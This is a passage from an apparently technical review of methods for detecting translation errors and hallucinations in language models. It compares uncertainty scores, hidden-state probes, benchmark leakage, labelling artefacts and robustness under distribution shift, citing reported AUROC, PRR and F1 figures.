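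Dropout variance also beat XCOMET's flags in average precision, but this is a poor measure of how much XCOMET can detect, because average precision rewards a good ranking and flags only divide the tokens into two groups. With graded scores instead of flags, XCOMET led on all three datasets. On mBART-50's Italian translations, 51% to 60% of the flagged tokens were errors, but the flags covered only 26% to 32% of all errors, so an editor who relied on the flags would miss most errors.

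The comparison with human editors also depends on the measure. XCOMET's graded scores have a higher average precision than the average editor, whose changes are yes-or-no judgments. The editor has a higher F1, 0.41 compared with 0.37, even though XCOMET's threshold was the best possible for the test labels.

Newer supervised detectors write out the errors they find instead of labelling tokens. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) trained Google's open model Gemma 3 to list each error with some surrounding text, to show which occurrence of a repeated word is wrong. The model's results were competitive with XCOMET's. Such detectors also make confident mistakes. For the "da" sentence, the detector in *Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Error Span Detection* gave a wrong annotation a higher likelihood than the correct human one.

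### Weak signals on a large model

On Aya 23, the best label-free score had an average precision of 0.10, compared with 0.05 for guessing and 0.16 for the best version of XCOMET. An F1 of 0.16 could mean, for example, that about five in six highlighted words are correct and five in six errors are missed, so few translators would want to work with the highlights.

The low figures are partly due to Aya making few errors. Only 5% of its tokens were marked as errors, and output entropy achieved twice the average precision of random guessing. For mBART-50, dropout variance scored about 40% higher than guessing, but it could at most have tripled guessing's score because a third of the tokens were errors. The results therefore don't show whether Aya's internal values are less informative than those of the smaller models.

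Much of the average comes from one language pair, Czech–Ukrainian, where output entropy reached 0.20, slightly more than any version of XCOMET. Over the other five pairs it averaged about 0.08, compared with 0.04 for guessing. For Japanese it reached only 0.03, compared with 0.02 for guessing.

Marashian and colleagues repeated the test on these five pairs and added translations by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. They chose each threshold using 100 separate sentences per language pair. Output entropy had an average F1 of 0.13 for both models, compared with 0.04 and 0.06 for guessing. For Aya, the best possible threshold had given about the same F1 on these pairs, so badly chosen thresholds do not explain the weak results.

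Asking the model to rate its confidence in each word, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", did not solve the problem of locating wrong words. The F1 was 0.17 for Llama and 0.10 for Aya. All the methods, whether they used internal states or stated confidence, were more precise on content words such as nouns and verbs than on function words.

### Editors who disagree

Editors sometimes change words they merely dislike, so a correction is not always evidence of an error. One English sentence in the NLLB data is a question about why people "jump through extra hoops" to install Google Maps. NLLB translated the idiom into Italian as "un salto in più" ("one more jump"). One editor replaced the jump with a step, another used an Italian idiom about somersaults, and a third rewrote most of the sentence and added a mention of iPhone users. Dropout variance was highest on the first half of "salto"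 (0.59) and on "devono" ("have to", 0.41), and close to zero on most other tokens. It was therefore high on the mistranslated idiom, but if the third editor's changes all count as errors, it was close to zero on most of them.

The editors differed greatly in how much they changed. The table gives average precision for four of the twelve.

| Editor | Tokens changed | Surprisal | Dropout variance | Attention entropy, average | XCOMET-XXL, flags |
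|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, third | 6% | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Italian, fifth | 22% | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Dutch, first | 7% | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Dutch, second | 34% | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

Attention entropy is as good as any label-free score and better than XCOMET's flags when judged by the third Italian editor, but barely better than guessing when judged by the fifth. Relying on only one of these editors could therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about attention.

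Sarti and colleagues therefore also counted how many of the six editors had changed each token and correlated the scores with this count. Adding editors raised the correlations, as expected for any score with some real signal, because individual preferences average out. But the correlation rose more for dropout variance than for the other good scores, and dropout variance overtook XCOMET's flags. Tokens on which the slightly altered networks disagree thus tend to be the ones that many editors change. With a single editor, the confidence intervals of the best methods largely overlapped, so a ranking based on one set of labels is unreliable.

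### Fabricated names and dates in long answers

To find the errors in a translation, an annotator needs only the two texts and knowledge of both languages. A summary can similarly be checked against its source. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2024) trained probes to mark passages that the given input does not support, and on two of three tasks the probes did at least as well as an expert annotator. But an annotator checking a biography that a model wrote from memory has to look up every detail.

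The usual automatic methods split a long answer into claims and search for evidence to check each one. One sentence can produce dozens of claims, each requiring several searches. They also rewrite the claims as separate sentences, so it is no longer clear which original tokens a wrong claim belongs to. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) labels entities instead. A name or a date has a clear beginning and end, and a probe can score it as soon as the model has written it.

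The researchers asked models for long answers about science, medicine, law, famous people and other topics. The prompts requested as many specific details as possible, which encourages fabrication. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web and marked each entity as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinations, even though some could be true but obscure.

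A human annotator agreed with Claude's labels on 84% of 50 entities. In a second check, on passages based on Wikipedia with 904 inserted errors, Claude found 80.6% of the errors but also flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. It missed errors only when it failed to pick out the altered words for labelling.

The probe is a logistic regression on the hidden state of each token, about 95% of the way through the layers. Training it on entity labels raises a difficulty, because in "born in 2002" perhaps only the last digits are wrong. The loss therefore has two parts:

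L = (1 − ω) Σᵢ wᵢ BCE(yᵢ, pᵢ) + ω Σₛ BCE(yₛ, max pᵢ in s)

BCE is the logistic regression loss, y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the probe's score for token i. The first part compares every token's score with its label and gives tokens inside entities ten times the weight (wᵢ) of other tokens. The second part uses only the highest score in each entity s, so it is low when at least one token in a fabricated entity scores high and every token in a supported entity scores low. During training, ω rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the loss from all tokens to the highest-scoring token in each entity.

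A second version adds LoRA adapters, which are small trainable changes to the layers below the probe. They make errors easier to detect from the hidden states, but they also change the model. Without a penalty for such changes, the adapters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a suitable penalty, accuracy was 71.2%, and the probe's AUROC fell by less than 0.01.

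### Results and cost

The main probes were trained on about 25,000 labelled answers from five models. The table gives AUROC for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. LongFact contains requests for detailed factual answers. The medical questions in HealthBench and the mathematics problems in MATH were not used in training. For MATH, each solution's score is the highest score of any token in it.

| Error score | LongFact | HealthBench | TriviaQA | MATH |
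|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.706 | 0.645 | 0.812 | 0.780 |
| Output entropy | 0.712 | 0.647 | 0.842 | 0.689 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.714 | 0.604 | 0.810 | 0.793 |
| Linear probe | 0.867 | 0.873 | 0.948 | 0.864 |
| Probe with LoRA | 0.905 | 0.906 | 0.983 | 0.875 |

The probes' advantage is largest on long answers. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, output entropy beat the linear probe on TriviaQA (0.938 vs. 0.918), and semantic entropy slightly beat it on MATH. Asking the models whether one of their sentences contained a hallucination worked fairly well on TriviaQA (AUROC 0.81 to 0.89) but poorly on long answers (0.58 to 0.68).

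Semantic entropy also needed far more computation. For each entity, the team took the text before it, sampled ten short continuations and had GPT-4.1 compare their meanings in pairs. An answer with 50 entities needs 500 continuations and 2,250 comparisons, while the linear probe adds only one small calculation per token. Sampling this way may also put semantic entropy at a disadvantage. After "She was born in", one continuation may give a year and another a city, and these count as different meanings even if both are right.

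These AUROCs are not comparable with the average precision of the translation scores. Obeso and colleagues tested the probes only on entities that Claude had already picked out, so false alarms on other words didn't count, whereas Sarti and colleagues scored every token. The probes were also trained on thousands of labelled errors, and the translation scores on none. Since the same labeller marked the training and test answers, a probe may score higher by learning the labeller's biases, such as a tendency to mark obscure details as wrong. On 224 answers, labels from a stronger Claude model gave slightly higher AUROCs, which suggests that the results don't depend on one model's biases, though both models come from the same company.

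When the threshold is set to falsely flag 10% of supported entities, the LoRA probe detects 72% of the hallucinated entities in Llama 3.3's LongFact answers, and the linear probe detects 65%. In an answer with 40 supported and 10 hallucinated entities, the LoRA probe would flag about seven of the hallucinated ones and four of the supported ones. These flags could help a reader decide what to check.

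The probe is less suitable for stopping the model automatically. Obeso and colleagues had Llama 3.3 answer short factual questions and replaced the answer with "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed 0.5. Without the probe, the model answered 76 out of 100 questions, 21 correctly and 55 incorrectly. With the probe, it answered 19, about 10 correctly and about 9 incorrectly. The probe therefore removed most of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the correct ones.

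### From short answers to long ones, and from entities to claims

In tests with Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on short TriviaQA questions were worse at finding hallucinations in long answers than probes trained on long answers, which cost much more to label. The gap was about 0.10 in AUROC, however many short examples the probes had. When tested on short questions, probes trained on long answers trailed those trained on short questions by less than 0.05. The results on MATH are more surprising, since a wrong solution needn't contain any fabricated entity. The probes may have learned a broader sign of error than their labels describe.

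Many factual errors involve no fabricated entity. A sentence can name a real senator and a real treaty and still be wrong about how the senator voted. For these errors, Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". Half of the marked passages were at most five tokens long, but the longer ones were closer to claims than to entities.

Claims are harder to mark because they overlap. In "Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1911", the words "won Nobel Prizes" belong to two claims, and one date could be wrong while the other is right. *SpanUQ* (2026) trained a detector that marks overlapping passages and estimates how uncertain each one is. The detector located the passages with an F1 of 0.910, compared with 0.653 for the best simple rule, which cuts the text into overlapping windows, and 0.079 for a standard tagger, which assigns each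 token to at most one passage. These figures measure how well each method finds uncertain passages, not false ones.

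## What hidden states add beyond the output text

A high AUROC shows that a probe can predict errors from hidden states, but not which information in them it uses. When a model processes an answer, its hidden states encode the wording, length and style of the text along with anything the model computed about the facts. If the wrong answers in a dataset differ in style from the right ones, a probe can succeed by detecting that difference, and so could a program given only the text. Researchers can measure what the hidden states add by comparing the probe with a detector that doesn't use them.

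### Clues in the test data

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) compared 22 detection methods using 12 open models and 6 datasets in *PARALLAX*. They ran all 22 only on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. For the other 11 models, they tested four detectors on two of the datasets.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu's control is a simple measure of text similarity. It counts the words in the hallucinated answer and in the right one, gives rare words more weight, and computes the cosine similarity between the two lists of counts. It uses nothing from inside a model, yet it reached an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a popular set of questions with right and hallucinated answers. To make the hallucinated answers, ChatGPT wrote two wrong answers to each question and then picked the more plausible one (*HaluEval*, 2023). The wrong answers therefore all come from ChatGPT and probably share a style that the right ones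 lack. Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that HaluEval and three of the other datasets place both answers in the prompt, so a model's hidden states contain both texts.

*PARALLAX* includes its own detector, DRIFT, among the methods. DRIFT averages the hidden states of an answer's tokens at each of four layers, 60% to 85% of the way through the model, and takes the differences between these averages for all six pairs of layers. A logistic regression then learns from labelled answers which differences indicate an error. Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues had already used the name DRIFT in January 2026 for another detector, which looks for inconsistencies in a model's internal representations. All DRIFT results below are for the *PARALLAX* detector.

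The table gives AUROC for some of the methods on Llama 3.3. TruthfulQA and HaluEval are two of the four datasets with both answers in the prompt.

| Method | Labelled errors | HaluEval | TruthfulQA | HaluBench | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity (control) | – | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.77 | – |
| DRIFT | Yes | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.47 |
| SAPLMA | Yes | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.46 |
| HaMI | Yes | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
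| PRISM | Yes | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Variance of activations over ten samples | Yes | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| HaloScope | No | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| INSIDE | No | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SelfCheckGPT | No | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Average log-probability | No | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

The control shows that the label can be predicted from the wording of HaluEval's answers when both answers are visible. It doesn't show that a particular detector used the wording. SAPLMA, the probe for true and false statements, could also have used it but scored only 0.54. A second run provides better evidence. When DRIFT scored freshly generated answers to HaluEval questions, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62, so most of the original result depended on how the test was built. The size of the drop is less certain, because other tables in the paper give 0.91 and 0.64 for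 DRIFT on HaluEval.

The leak is easy to avoid. *CHORD* (2026) gives the model only HaluEval's passage and question, has it write its own answer, and uses the stored wrong answer only to help grade the result.

On HaluBench, Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that two supervised probes, DRIFT and SAPLMA, pass, while label-free methods stay near chance. Both probes averaged 0.88 over the 12 models. A version of DRIFT that joins the hidden states of different layers instead of subtracting them did equally well, so the differences between layers add little. The table shows a less clear split between methods than they conclude, since several other supervised methods also did well and some label-free ones reached 0.67 or 0.68. Guessing on 500 examples usually gives between 0.45 and 0.55, so 0.67 is weak but probably not chance.

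HaluBench may also contain clues in the text. The control scores about 0.50 on it in one of the paper's diagrams, but 0.77 in the results table. DRIFT still leads the control by a substantial margin, about 0.14, though a model trained on labelled text might narrow the gap.

Most methods failed on RAGTruth, a set of responses based on given documents, including both probes that had succeeded on HaluBench. The paper reports that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57, but its table lists 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for the variance of activations. The second score is far too high to be chance, so the results contradict the paper's claim that nothing works on RAGTruth.

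### Whose answers the detectors scored

The labels in RAGTruth and HaluBench belong to stored answers, although Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe both as sets in which the model responds freely. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) collected its answers from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, three Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B, none of which is among the 12 models in *PARALLAX*. HaluBench combines six older datasets, and *Token-Guard* (2026) lists HaluEval and RAGTruth among them. Llama 3.3 was therefore processing other models' text, so its scores on these sets are weak evidence about self-detection.

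This could also explain some of the failures. INSIDE samples ten answers from Llama 3.3, so its score measures Llama's uncertainty about the question, not the quality of a stored answer. If a dataset pairs each question with a right and a wrong answer, both get the same score and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. INSIDE scored 0.50 on three of the four datasets in the table. A label-free method that fails on these datasets might still detect errors in Llama's own answers.

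Even in natural responses, knowing which model wrote a response can help predict whether it contains a hallucination. OpenAI's two models hallucinated in about 14% of their RAGTruth responses, compared with 66% for Mistral 7B. Ranking all the responses only by which model wrote them would give an AUROC of about 0.74, calculated from the counts that Niu and colleagues report. A detector could therefore reach that score by recognising the models' styles, without detecting hallucinations. The probes in *PARALLAX* evidently didn't learn even this, perhaps because they had only about 400 training examples or because the sample did not mix the models' responses evenly.

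### Labels and answer length

The way answers are labelled right or wrong can also make scores misleading. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares two automatic ways of labelling answers to trivia-style questions. One marks an answer wrong if its ROUGE-L word overlap with the reference is below 0.3, and the other uses GPT-4o mini as a judge. Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers.

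ROUGE-L and the language-model judge both caught 96% of the answers that people considered wrong. But people agreed with only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L marked as wrong, compared with 74% for the judge, so the judge's labels also contain many errors. These figures exaggerate the problem somewhat, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed.

Replacing ROUGE-L labels with the judge's labels greatly changed the detectors' results. For Mistral's answers to Natural Questions, perplexity's AUROC dropped from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a 45.9% drop, dividing the difference by the new value, but relative to the old value the drop is 31%. INSIDE's EigenScore fell from 0.873 to 0.669, and semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. The effect was much smaller for Llama 3.1, where perplexity's average AUROC over three datasets rose slightly,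 from 0.715 to 0.725.

Length explains part of this, because ROUGE-L penalises long answers and so rewards detectors that respond to length. In one experiment, four repetitions of the sentences in Mistral's answers raised the AUROC on Natural Questions from 0.852 to 0.964, although the repetition added no information.

EigenScore appears to depend heavily on length. Its correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. When the models saw a few example answers in the prompt and the language model judged the results, the average length of ten sampled answers was itself a decent error score:

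| Error score | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of ten answers | 0.721 | 0.713 |
| EigenScore | 0.747 | 0.694 |
| Perplexity | 0.784 | 0.635 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.773 | 0.732 |

Wrong answers really were longer in these datasets, so length is a legitimate clue, but nobody needs hidden states to count words.

Human labels can cause problems too. RAGTruth counts a detail that the documents do not mention as a hallucination even if it is true, such as the correct name of a local officer. This penalises a probe that recognises true statements. Niu and colleagues mark such cases separately.

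### Adding hidden states to a strong baseline

As in translation, a score that does well on its own may add little to other signals. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a detector improves when hidden states are added to all the other available signals. They scored Qwen2.5 7B's and Llama 3.1 8B's own answers to two computer security tasks.

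In the recall task, the model reads the name and description of an attack technique or software weakness and has to give its catalogue number. A response counts as wrong if it contains a number that doesn't exist in the catalogue. A real number for the wrong entry counts as right, so the task measures fabrication rather than accuracy. The other task uses multiple-choice questions, and an answer is wrong if it differs from the reference.

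The baseline combines five kinds of information: which answer the model gave, surface features such as length, the words of the output, the words of the prompt, and a group of generation signals that includes token probabilities and the agreement among repeated samples. A logistic regression turns each kind into a score, and another combines the five scores. Li and colleagues then add a sixth score, based on the hidden states about 70% of the way through the model. The gain is

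Δ = AUROC(baseline + hidden states) − AUROC(baseline)

The paper's abstract gives gains of about 0.004 for recall and 0.039 for multiple choice. The first four rows of the table show the main analysis, but not all of the abstract's figures come from it. The last column shows the gain divided by the gap between the baseline and a perfect score of 1.

| Model and task | Baseline | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain | Share of possible gain |
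|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, recall | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 | 14% |
| Llama, recall | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 | 14% |
| Qwen, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 | 16% |
| Llama, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 | 24% |
| Llama, multiple choice, full response in baseline | 0.7689 | 0.7916 | 0.8075 | 0.0387 | 17% |

The 0.039 for multiple choice is Llama's gain in the last row. The main baseline includes only the text of the chosen option, but Llama usually explains its choice at length. Adding the explanation improved the baseline, so the hidden states added less. Qwen usually answers with a single letter, so the same change made little difference to its gain (0.0277).

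The main results for recall are gains of 0.004 for Llama and 0.0043 for Qwen, obtained with different methods. For Qwen, Li and colleagues used hidden states from when the model read a separate sentence stating that the number exists in the catalogue, rather than those from its response. About 94% of the test sentences also appeared in the training data, so the probe may have partly memorised which numbers are real.

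The gain on recall is small partly because the baseline was already nearly perfect. For Qwen, the baseline AUROC is 0.9889, so even a perfect detector would add only 0.0111. The catalogue number alone predicts errors with an AUROC of 0.9826, since a detector can learn which numbers are fabricated. As a share of the possible gain, hidden states helped about as much on recall as they did on Qwen's multiple-choice answers. In another analysis, Li and colleagues divided the catalogue numbers into five blocks and tested on one block at a time. The baseline fell to 0.8094 and the gain rose to 0.0285. This is not the same task, because they also had to redefine the labels for each block, but the result fits the explanation that the high baseline limited the gain.

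Without token probabilities and repeated samples, the baseline's score on multiple choice falls from 0.82 to 0.57 for Qwen. Adding hidden states raises it to 0.83, a gain of 0.26. The gain for Llama is 0.22. Hidden states therefore help a lot when a detector has only the words of the question and answer, but much less when it also has probabilities and samples. Much of the information about errors in the hidden states is apparently also present in the output probabilities.

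The baseline only counts words and short strings of characters in the text. A language model that can interpret the question could extract far more information from the same text, which would probably further reduce the gain from hidden states.

### A different model as the reader

If a model's hidden states contain information about its errors that the output text lacks, a probe on them should detect those errors better than a probe on another model that reads the same text. Gupta and Buscaldi (2026) tested this in *External Observers May See More Clearly* with classifiers that label each token as the beginning of a hallucination, its continuation, or neither.

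When Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) read text written by the slightly smaller SmolLM2, the best classifier using Gemma's hidden states detected where hallucinations began with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.471. SmolLM2's own hidden states gave 0.362, and guessing would give 0.024. Gemma is the more capable model, however, so its hidden states may simply represent the text better.

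Gupta and Buscaldi therefore also ran RAGTruth answers written by the 7-billion-parameter Mistral through SmolLM2, which has 1.7 billion parameters. They compared five classifiers, three of which use a conditional random field (CRF). A CRF accounts for which labels can follow each other, so a label that continues a span can only appear after one that begins it.

| Classifier | Mistral's own hidden states | SmolLM2's hidden states |
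|---|---|---|
| Each token separately | 0.172 | 0.130 |
| Recurrent network | 0.205 | 0.193 |
| Recurrent network with CRF | 0.172 | 0.227 |
| Recurrent network with attention and CRF | 0.221 | 0.242 |
| BERT with CRF | 0.043 | 0.079 |
| Guessing | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The smaller outside model's hidden states gave the best result, but Mistral's own scored higher with the two simplest classifiers. The test answers contain only 57 places where a hallucination begins, and each classifier was trained once, so a few tokens could reverse the order. The experiment shows that Mistral had no clear advantage in detecting its own errors, but it does not show that outside models are generally better at it. Both sets of hidden states scored far above guessing, which is further evidence that such methods can work on RAGTruth, although finding hallucinated words within an answer is a different task from ranking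 whole answers.

Larger experiments also show that a more capable model can predict another model's errors better than that model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3, each with about 70 billion parameters, to predict whether their own and each other's answers to MMLU exam questions were right. Qwen2.5 predicted Llama 3's correctness better than Llama 3 did. A capable model can often tell that an answer is wrong, whichever model wrote it, because it knows the right one.

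Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found a small exception in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes on the hidden states at the end of a question to predict whether a model would answer it correctly. Over all questions, probes on a model's own hidden states did not consistently outperform probes on other models' hidden states. But the models were right or wrong together on about 80% of the factual questions, so a probe that predicts one model's success also predicts another's.

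Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. On TriviaQA, predictions from a model's own hidden states now had an AUROC 0.015 to 0.034 higher, averaged over layers, than the best predictions from another model's hidden states. On maths problems, a model's own hidden states gave no advantage. The researchers suggest that success on factual questions depends on what a particular model can recall, while the difficulty of a maths problem can be detected from any model's hidden states.

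This choice of questions puts the outside probe at a disadvantage, because anything it has learned about the other model's success now leads to wrong predictions. The difference is still evidence that hidden states contain some information specific to one model. The amount is small, though, and most of what a probe detects could come from the question and answer. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence that hidden states contain information about a model's errors beyond what is in the text, unless a capable outside reader fails to detect the errors in the same answers.

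### Cheaper and earlier detection

Someone who only wants to catch errors may not care whether the same information is available elsewhere. Hidden states can still be the source that requires the least extra computation, since the model produces them anyway. On Qwen's multiple-choice answers, hidden states alone had an AUROC of 0.829, practically the same as the 0.826 of the generation signals, which require six responses per question.

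The difference in computing time is larger for long answers. Hussain and Kantarcioglu measured about 0.1 seconds per answer for SAPLMA once the hidden states were stored. SelfCheckGPT needs ten additional answers from the model, which they estimate takes about ten minutes of computing time per question on a 70-billion-parameter model. Token probabilities also require almost no extra computation, so a probe's speed is a reason to use it only if it outperforms them.

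Hidden states may also reveal an error before it appears in the text. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on a model that passes its hidden states through the same layers several times. The paper took responses that had not stated an answer after 48 tokens and used the hidden states up to that point to predict whether the final answer would be right. The AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for surface features and 0.641 for a classifier that counts words in the prompt and those 48 tokens.

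Only 45 of the 412 responses were wrong, so the hidden states' lead over word counts is uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.21). A language model trained to read the same text was a stronger baseline than word counts, and across questions the hidden states did not beat every text-based method. But running a second language model takes extra computation, while a linear probe could be used to stop a response after 48 tokens if it is likely to fail, saving the computation needed to write the rest.

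## Performance on new datasets, tasks and languages

Because labelled answers are expensive to collect, a probe is much more useful if people can train it once and then use it on other kinds of questions. Most of the results above come from test questions in the same dataset as the training questions. In practice, questions may differ from the training questions in subject, format or language, which researchers call distribution shift.

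In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026) trained more than 2,000 probes to measure how much worse detectors perform on data unlike their training data. Their evaluation, ProbeDrift, measures whether the detectors' scores still rank good answers above bad ones, whereas the 2020 translation study checked only whether average confidence fell on unfamiliar text.

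### Five sets of training data

ProbeDrift keeps the test questions fixed and changes the training data, always using 1,800 labelled answers. These are the five conditions for a test on TriviaQA:

| Condition | Training data |
|---|---|
| Same dataset | Other TriviaQA questions |
| Nine other datasets | 200 examples each from six question-answering and three summarisation sets |
| One dataset, same task | MedQUAD, a set of medical questions |
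| Three datasets, other task | 600 summaries each from SamSum, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail |
| One dataset, other task | SamSum, summaries of chat conversations |

Three of the test sets (SciQ, TriviaQA and CoQA) have short answers, averaging about two words. The other three (PubMedQA, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail) have long answers, averaging about 38 words. For the two summarisation sets, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, the "other task" is question answering. Stacey and colleagues mostly measured quality with AlignScore, which here estimates how well an answer agrees with the reference, and reported the PRR.

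### Short answers

The table gives the average PRR on the three short-answer datasets for Llama 3.1 8B. Uhead is a small transformer that takes attention weights and token probabilities as input. SATMD measures how far an answer's hidden states are from those of training examples, and HUQ-SATMD combines this distance with sequence probability, the product of the answer's token probabilities.

| Detector | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | One dataset, same task | Three datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
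|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA's network, middle layer | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| SAPLMA's network, last layer | 0.54 | 0.26 | −0.12 | −0.14 | 0.18 |
| Uhead, one layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Lookback Lens | 0.27 | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.13 | 0.19 |
| SATMD | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.15 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| HUQ-SATMD | 0.58 | 0.59 | −0.14 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Sequence probability | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

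The middle-layer probe is slightly better than sequence probability when its training data comes from the same dataset. With any other training data it is worse, and it loses about half of its PRR when trained only on summaries. HUQ-SATMD is the only detector that beats sequence probability under any shift, by 0.02 after training on nine other datasets. For Gemma 2 9B, sequence probability is better than the middle-layer probe even on the dataset the probe was trained on, with a PRR of 0.64 compared with 0.58.

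Sequence probability uses no training data, so its PRR stays at 0.57 when the training data changes. Its performance still varies by dataset, and its PRR for Llama ranged from 0.45 on CoQA to 0.69 on TriviaQA. Some of its success also seems to come from answer length. On SciQ it scored 0.58, while perplexity, which averages over tokens, scored only 0.20. The two methods did equally well on CoQA and TriviaQA.

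The five conditions are not strictly ordered by difficulty. The middle-layer probe did worse after training on medical questions (0.26) than after training on summaries (0.32 and 0.35), although a change of task should be the larger shift. The low figure comes mostly from CoQA, where the PRR fell to 0.03. On TriviaQA, the same probe still reached 0.46. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that a change of dataset can alter the subject, answer length and difficulty at once.

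Each figure in the table also comes from a single training run, and that run scored somewhat above average. On a smaller selection of three datasets, the middle-layer probe's published run scored 0.36 after training on nine other datasets and 0.30 after training on the other task, compared with five-run averages of 0.31 and 0.22.

Lookback Lens did poorly even without a shift. One reason may be that trivia questions usually come without a document to look back at. Stacey and colleagues also replaced its logistic regression with linear regression so it could learn from graded quality scores. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how Lookback Lens would transfer between tasks that do involve a document.

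### Long answers

On long answers, detectors trained on other data had almost no success:

| Detector | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | One dataset, same task | Several datasets, other task | One dataset, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-layer probe, Llama | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Middle-layer probe, Gemma | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Lookback Lens, Llama | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
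| Sequence probability, Llama | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Sequence probability, Gemma | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 |

Sequence probability did no better than chance here, so it can't serve as a fallback when a probe fails. Eight other label-free scores, including semantic entropy and lexical similarity, averaged at most 0.10 for Llama.

Stacey and colleagues also tested the LoRA version of the entity probes that Obeso and colleagues had trained on about 10,000 examples. The PRR was −0.02 on long answers and 0.38 on short ones. The test may understate the probes' performance because it treated each whole answer as one entity.

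The bad results on long answers also depend on how the researchers measured quality. One researcher picked the better output in each of 50 pairs from each of three datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 means no relation, AlignScore's agreement with these choices was 0.84 for TriviaQA and 0.32 for XSum. GPT-5's judgments agreed better on both (0.94 and 0.52), but the XSum figures are very uncertain because there were so few pairs.

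Stacey and colleagues then trained and tested the middle-layer probe with each kind of label. These are the PRRs for Llama's answers to PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions:

| Labels in training | Labels in the test | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Three datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | AlignScore | 0.39 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| AlignScore | GPT-5 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
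| GPT-5 | AlignScore | −0.08 | −0.11 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.46 |

A probe trained only on summaries scored 0.46 on biomedical questions when GPT-5 labelled both the training and test data, but 0.19 when AlignScore did. The two measures evidently capture different things. For example, AlignScore gives low scores to PubMedQA answers that are only "yes" or "no", so a probe trained on it may partly learn to recognise one-word answers. The failure on long answers is therefore well established for AlignScore but not for correctness in general. The GPT-5 result comes from one model and one dataset, and the same judge labelled the training and test data.

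### Choices that matter only under shift

Stacey and colleagues varied one part of the probe at a time on SciQ, TriviaQA and PubMedQA. The table gives average PRRs for Llama and Gemma.

| What the probe reads | Same dataset | Nine other datasets | Three datasets, other task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer, average over answer tokens | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Last layer, average over answer tokens | 0.52 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
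| Middle layer, last answer token | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Middle layer, random answer token | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Middle layer, last token before the answer | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Attention to the previous token | 0.54 | 0.28 | 0.13 |

Averaging the answer's hidden states and reading only the last one work almost equally well on the training dataset (0.58 and 0.57). After training on another task, averaging does much better (0.25 and 0.09). Even a random answer token then does better than the last one, although it does much worse on the original dataset.

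Across six models, probes on the middle layer beat probes on the last layer by 0.04 on the training dataset and by 0.15 when trained on another task. In Qwen2.5 3B, however, the later layers transferred better than the middle one. Many earlier comparisons used the last layer as their baseline, which makes a new method look more robust than it would next to a middle-layer probe.

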